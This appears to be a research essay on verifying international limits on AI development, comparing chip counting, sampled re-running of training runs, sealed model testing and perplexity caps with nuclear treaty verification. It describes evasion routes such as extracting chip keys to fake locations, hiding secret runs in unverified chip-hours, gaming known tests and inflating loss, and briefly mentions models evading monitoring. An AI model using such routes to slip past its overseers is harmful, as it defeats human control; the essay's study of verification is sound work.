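The simplest method is for inspectors to visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras that would show anyone removing chips. Under START, each side similarly declared its nuclear missiles and let the other's inspectors check them. Scher and Thiergart think chip inspections could start immediately if governments allowed access. Timing a chip's replies to a distant server can help establish its location without access to the data centre, but this relies on a secret key inside the chip. A state that extracted the key could make another machine answer in the chip's place.

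Inspectors also have to know about undeclared chips. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the few factories that make them, rather than searching for secret data centres. A cheating state could spread one training run over many sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, which would be hard to find.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for AI equivalents of 24 tools the IAEA uses. For example, nuclear plants have to submit itemised lists of their material, and data centres could submit similar lists of their hardware. Krawec rates the feasibility of hardware lists as low because no international body has the power to demand them. Voluntary reports by developers get a medium rating, and a database of news, research papers and shipping records gets a high one because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. But these ratings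 mostly measure how easily someone could start using each tool, and public records alone are unlikely to reveal a secret training run. The IAEA uses its own database mainly to check what states have told it.

### Re-running part of the training

Even if inspectors know where every chip is, they still have to find out what the chips are doing. The leading method resembles the IAEA's accounting for plutonium, but counts chip-hours instead of kilograms. A data centre's owner declares all the work its chips have done, inspectors verify a sample, and the owner shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden training run.

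Suppose a company declares that it trained a model on 4,000 chips for 60 days, or 5.76 million chip-hours. Inspectors could check this without seeing the model:

1. During training, the company saves a copy of the model every 86 minutes, about 1,000 copies in all. For each copy, and for the code and data used to produce it, the company's computers calculate a cryptographic commitment. This is a short string that identifies a file without revealing its contents. The company gives the strings to the inspectors straight away.
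2. After training, the inspectors pick 60 of the 1,000 intervals at random.
3. The company brings the files for those intervals to a neutral data centre that both sides guard. A computer there recalculates the strings. If they match, these are the original files.
4. The computer repeats the training for each chosen interval and compares the result with the next saved copy. Chips can round numbers slightly differently, so it has to accept a very close match.
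5. The inspectors learn only whether each interval matched and how many chip-hours it took. Both sides then watch the staff erase the files.

If the company had falsified 5% of the intervals, the chance of catching at least one would be

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%.

The check repeats only 6% of the work, which would take 4,000 chips less than four days. Without a measurement of the chip-hours, the company could exaggerate how long a small job took and use the spare time for a secret one.

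Over a year, 4,000 chips provide about 35 million chip-hours. If inspectors verify 30 million, the remaining 5 million are slightly too few for a second training run of the same size. But two such data centres would together have 10 million unverified chip-hours, which is enough. Better algorithms would let a cheat do more with the unverified chip-hours, so inspectors would have to verify a larger share each year.

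This method isn't ready, mainly because no neutral data centre exists that both Washington and Beijing would trust with their most valuable software. Scher and Thiergart also suggest a cruder method that doesn't require access to anyone's code. Like one of the chip designs RAND examined, it would allow fast connections only within fixed groups of perhaps 128 chips. This limit would be less effective against training methods that exchange updates less often. Another possibility is chips that can only run models. The market for chips specialised in running models has grown since 2024, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the report, but a determined state might still be able to train on them.

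### Testing a secret model

Inspectors have to test what a model can do without taking a copy, and they have to know that it's the one in use. A country could submit a weaker model, just as it could hand over a fake warhead for dismantling. The AI equivalent of the information barrier, the sealed box for measuring warheads, would be a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. Cryptographic commitments could show that the tested model is the one in use.

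Inspectors also need to keep their tests secret, because a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons may contain dangerous information, and a developer who knew the questions could train the model to pass. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic in which each party kept its own data private. They inspected the code together and then ran it on data from several organisations. Harack thinks this technology is good enough for commercial models today, but would not count on it to withstand an attack by the United States or China.

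Even a perfectly sealed test can detect only what it checks for. An information barrier can check for a known quantity of plutonium, but nobody has a complete list of the dangerous things an AI model might do. MIRI judges that in 2026 AI models' abilities are still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

### Baker's comparison with nuclear treaties

In 2023, Baker published the first detailed comparison between verifying nuclear agreements and verifying AI ones. It covers large training runs on specialised chips that have checks built in. Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear negotiators had overcome.

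Companies and governments would worry about revealing the locations of data centres, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less. Governments would also lack legal powers and precedents, so Baker recommends starting with a limited system that they can expand. The IAEA began with research reactors, and the two superpowers inspected each other's medium-range missiles before their long-range ones.

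The comparison covers each difficulty separately, but an AI treaty would have to overcome all of them together. A limited verification system can also give false confidence. Baker acknowledges that early IAEA inspections repeatedly missed undeclared nuclear sites, although every one of those secret programmes was discovered or abandoned before it produced a bomb. An AI treaty might not allow that much time to correct mistakes, because a developer can train a large model in two months.

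Companies have since done more than governments to build the tools Baker called for. Nvidia's location software now covers many thousands of chips, and the OpenMined demonstration showed that organisations can test private data without exchanging it. But these efforts involved only willing parties and don't show that the tools would stop a hostile state. Unofficial contacts are growing too. In November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers, including Ding, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which draws on past cooperation between the US and China.

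### Who would inspect, and how closely?

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari of Uppsala University examined 99 verification measures in 33 past treaties to study how an AI inspectorate might work (*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*). In treaties between two states, the parties did the inspecting themselves 95% of the time. Treaties with many members used an institution's inspectors about ten times as often as two-party treaties did, and these institutions relied much more on remote monitoring.

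One proposal would create an international organisation to continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud services. Unusual readings would trigger an inspection automatically, because states seldom demand one when the suspect has a powerful ally. Under the test-ban treaty, by contrast, an inspection requires the votes of 30 council members. An automatic trigger would have to be very accurate, though. If the organisation watched 1,000 data centres and wrongly flagged 1% of them each month, it would make 120 unnecessary inspections a year, more than three times the annual total that New START allowed.

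Staffing would also be difficult. Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. AI also changes so quickly that inspectors would have to keep revising their procedures.

The other Uppsala analysis gives a reason to start with fewer countries. When Wan and colleagues scored 31 agreements on the strength of their verification, those covering more dangerous weapons averaged about 14 points higher on a 100-point scale. But there were large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no agreed inspection system, scored only 19, while the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly over each other's territory, scored 36. Wan and colleagues think the politics of the negotiations explain these exceptions better than the danger of the weapons does. The highest scores went to American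 treaties with Moscow, where both sides wanted strict checks and could insist on them.

They expect reporting requirements for AI to be more achievable than deep access to models and training data. Based on this record, an agreement between the United States and China would have the best chance of including stricter checks, and other countries could join later.

### Choosing what to limit

Inspectors also need something to measure. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods improved, but developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI argued that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the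 proposal leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check it and what would happen to a company that broke it.

The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for it eight days earlier, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

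loss = average of −ln *p*, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, and lower perplexity means better prediction. Pachocki argues that progress on prediction is the main source of surprising new abilities, so a limit on perplexity could work even when nobody knows which ability will come next.

One problem is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,300. One model divides the passage into 1,300 tokens, so its loss per token is 1.0. The other divides it into 1,600, so its loss per token is 0.81, which makes it look better than the first. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warns that this difference would make Anthropic's models seem closer to any limit than OpenAI's.

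The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests had a similar problem until the United States and the Soviet Union calibrated their yield measurements. AI companies could likewise test their models on the same secret text and divide the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens.

Calibration would not settle the objections that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Perplexity covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and not reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and gets feedback. According to Kaplan's figures, reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored lower on a combined measure of ability, 137 to 149. A limit set between their losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the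 more capable model.

The limit would also be easy to evade, Kaplan argues, because a developer could make the loss worse without making the model less capable. This would cost almost nothing, whereas a state that wants to hide the size of a nuclear test has to dig an enormous cavity. Finally, the limit would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions.

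Past progress supports the first objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's published perplexity scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed most of the company's progress in that time. But Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that open models with the same perplexity improve only about half as fast as the best open models. If closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov doesn't assume, a limit could slow progress by up to half.

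Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall ability, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to the dangers themselves but harder for an outsider to check, especially the last, which depends on how a company works internally. The yield dispute was simpler because the treaty limited yield itself, which engineers could measure directly, while no direct measurement of an AI model's danger exists. Kaplan's doubts seem sincere, since the reply included Anthropic's own loss curve and an offer to work on shared measures.

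### Missing tools or missing will?

Some people think governments can't agree to limit AI because they have no reliable way to check each other's compliance. Baker warned that this problem could defeat a treaty even if states agreed on the rules. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that the two countries don't need trust if they have shared warning signs and brakes they can enforce. On this view, better tools would make an agreement possible.

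Others think the main obstacle is political. The United States and China each see the other as the problem, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Scher and Thiergart partly support both views. They found that most of the methods needed years of research, but that governments could often make up for missing technology by letting inspectors in.

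At their November 2026 summit in Shenzhen, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI, but neither government explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The agreement shows that governments will make a promise about AI that nobody can check, at least when it demands little of them, but it doesn't settle whether they would accept a more demanding agreement without verification.

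A better test would be to propose something that needs no new technology, such as letting each side count the chips in a few of the other's declared data centres. A government that refused this while complaining about inadequate tools would probably have another reason for refusing. If it accepted the count but refused to let anyone re-run its training for fear of revealing its secrets, inadequate tools would be the more likely obstacle.

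Sceptics could also say in advance how reliable verification would have to be to satisfy them, so that others could see whether they changed their minds once engineers achieved it. The US Senate never reconsidered the nuclear test ban after detection improved. The 150-kiloton treaty did enter into force soon after the two sides calibrated their measurements, but relations between them were also improving.

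Inspectors could begin counting AI chips now, but no rival governments have agreed to count each other's, which suggests a lack of political will. The tools for checking training runs and testing secret models are inadequate, so even a willing government would have good reason to hesitate before agreeing to either.

Political will can change faster than technology. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an Associated Press-NORC poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. That concern doesn't amount to support for a treaty, but a serious accident could turn it into support.

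The nuclear record shows the value of starting early. The first successful Corona flight came 12 years before the United States and the Soviet Union signed a missile agreement that relied on satellites. The Pentagon's seismic research came too late for the 1963 treaty, but later negotiators used its stations and measurements. But the two governments signed the 150-kiloton limit before they had calibrated their instruments, and then argued about the results for more than a decade.

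If a neutral data centre takes four years to design and build, and an accident makes both governments willing to sign a treaty for only two, work that starts after the accident will finish too late. Early research isn't always used, however. Scientists demonstrated an information barrier on a real weapon component in 2000, and no treaty has used one since.
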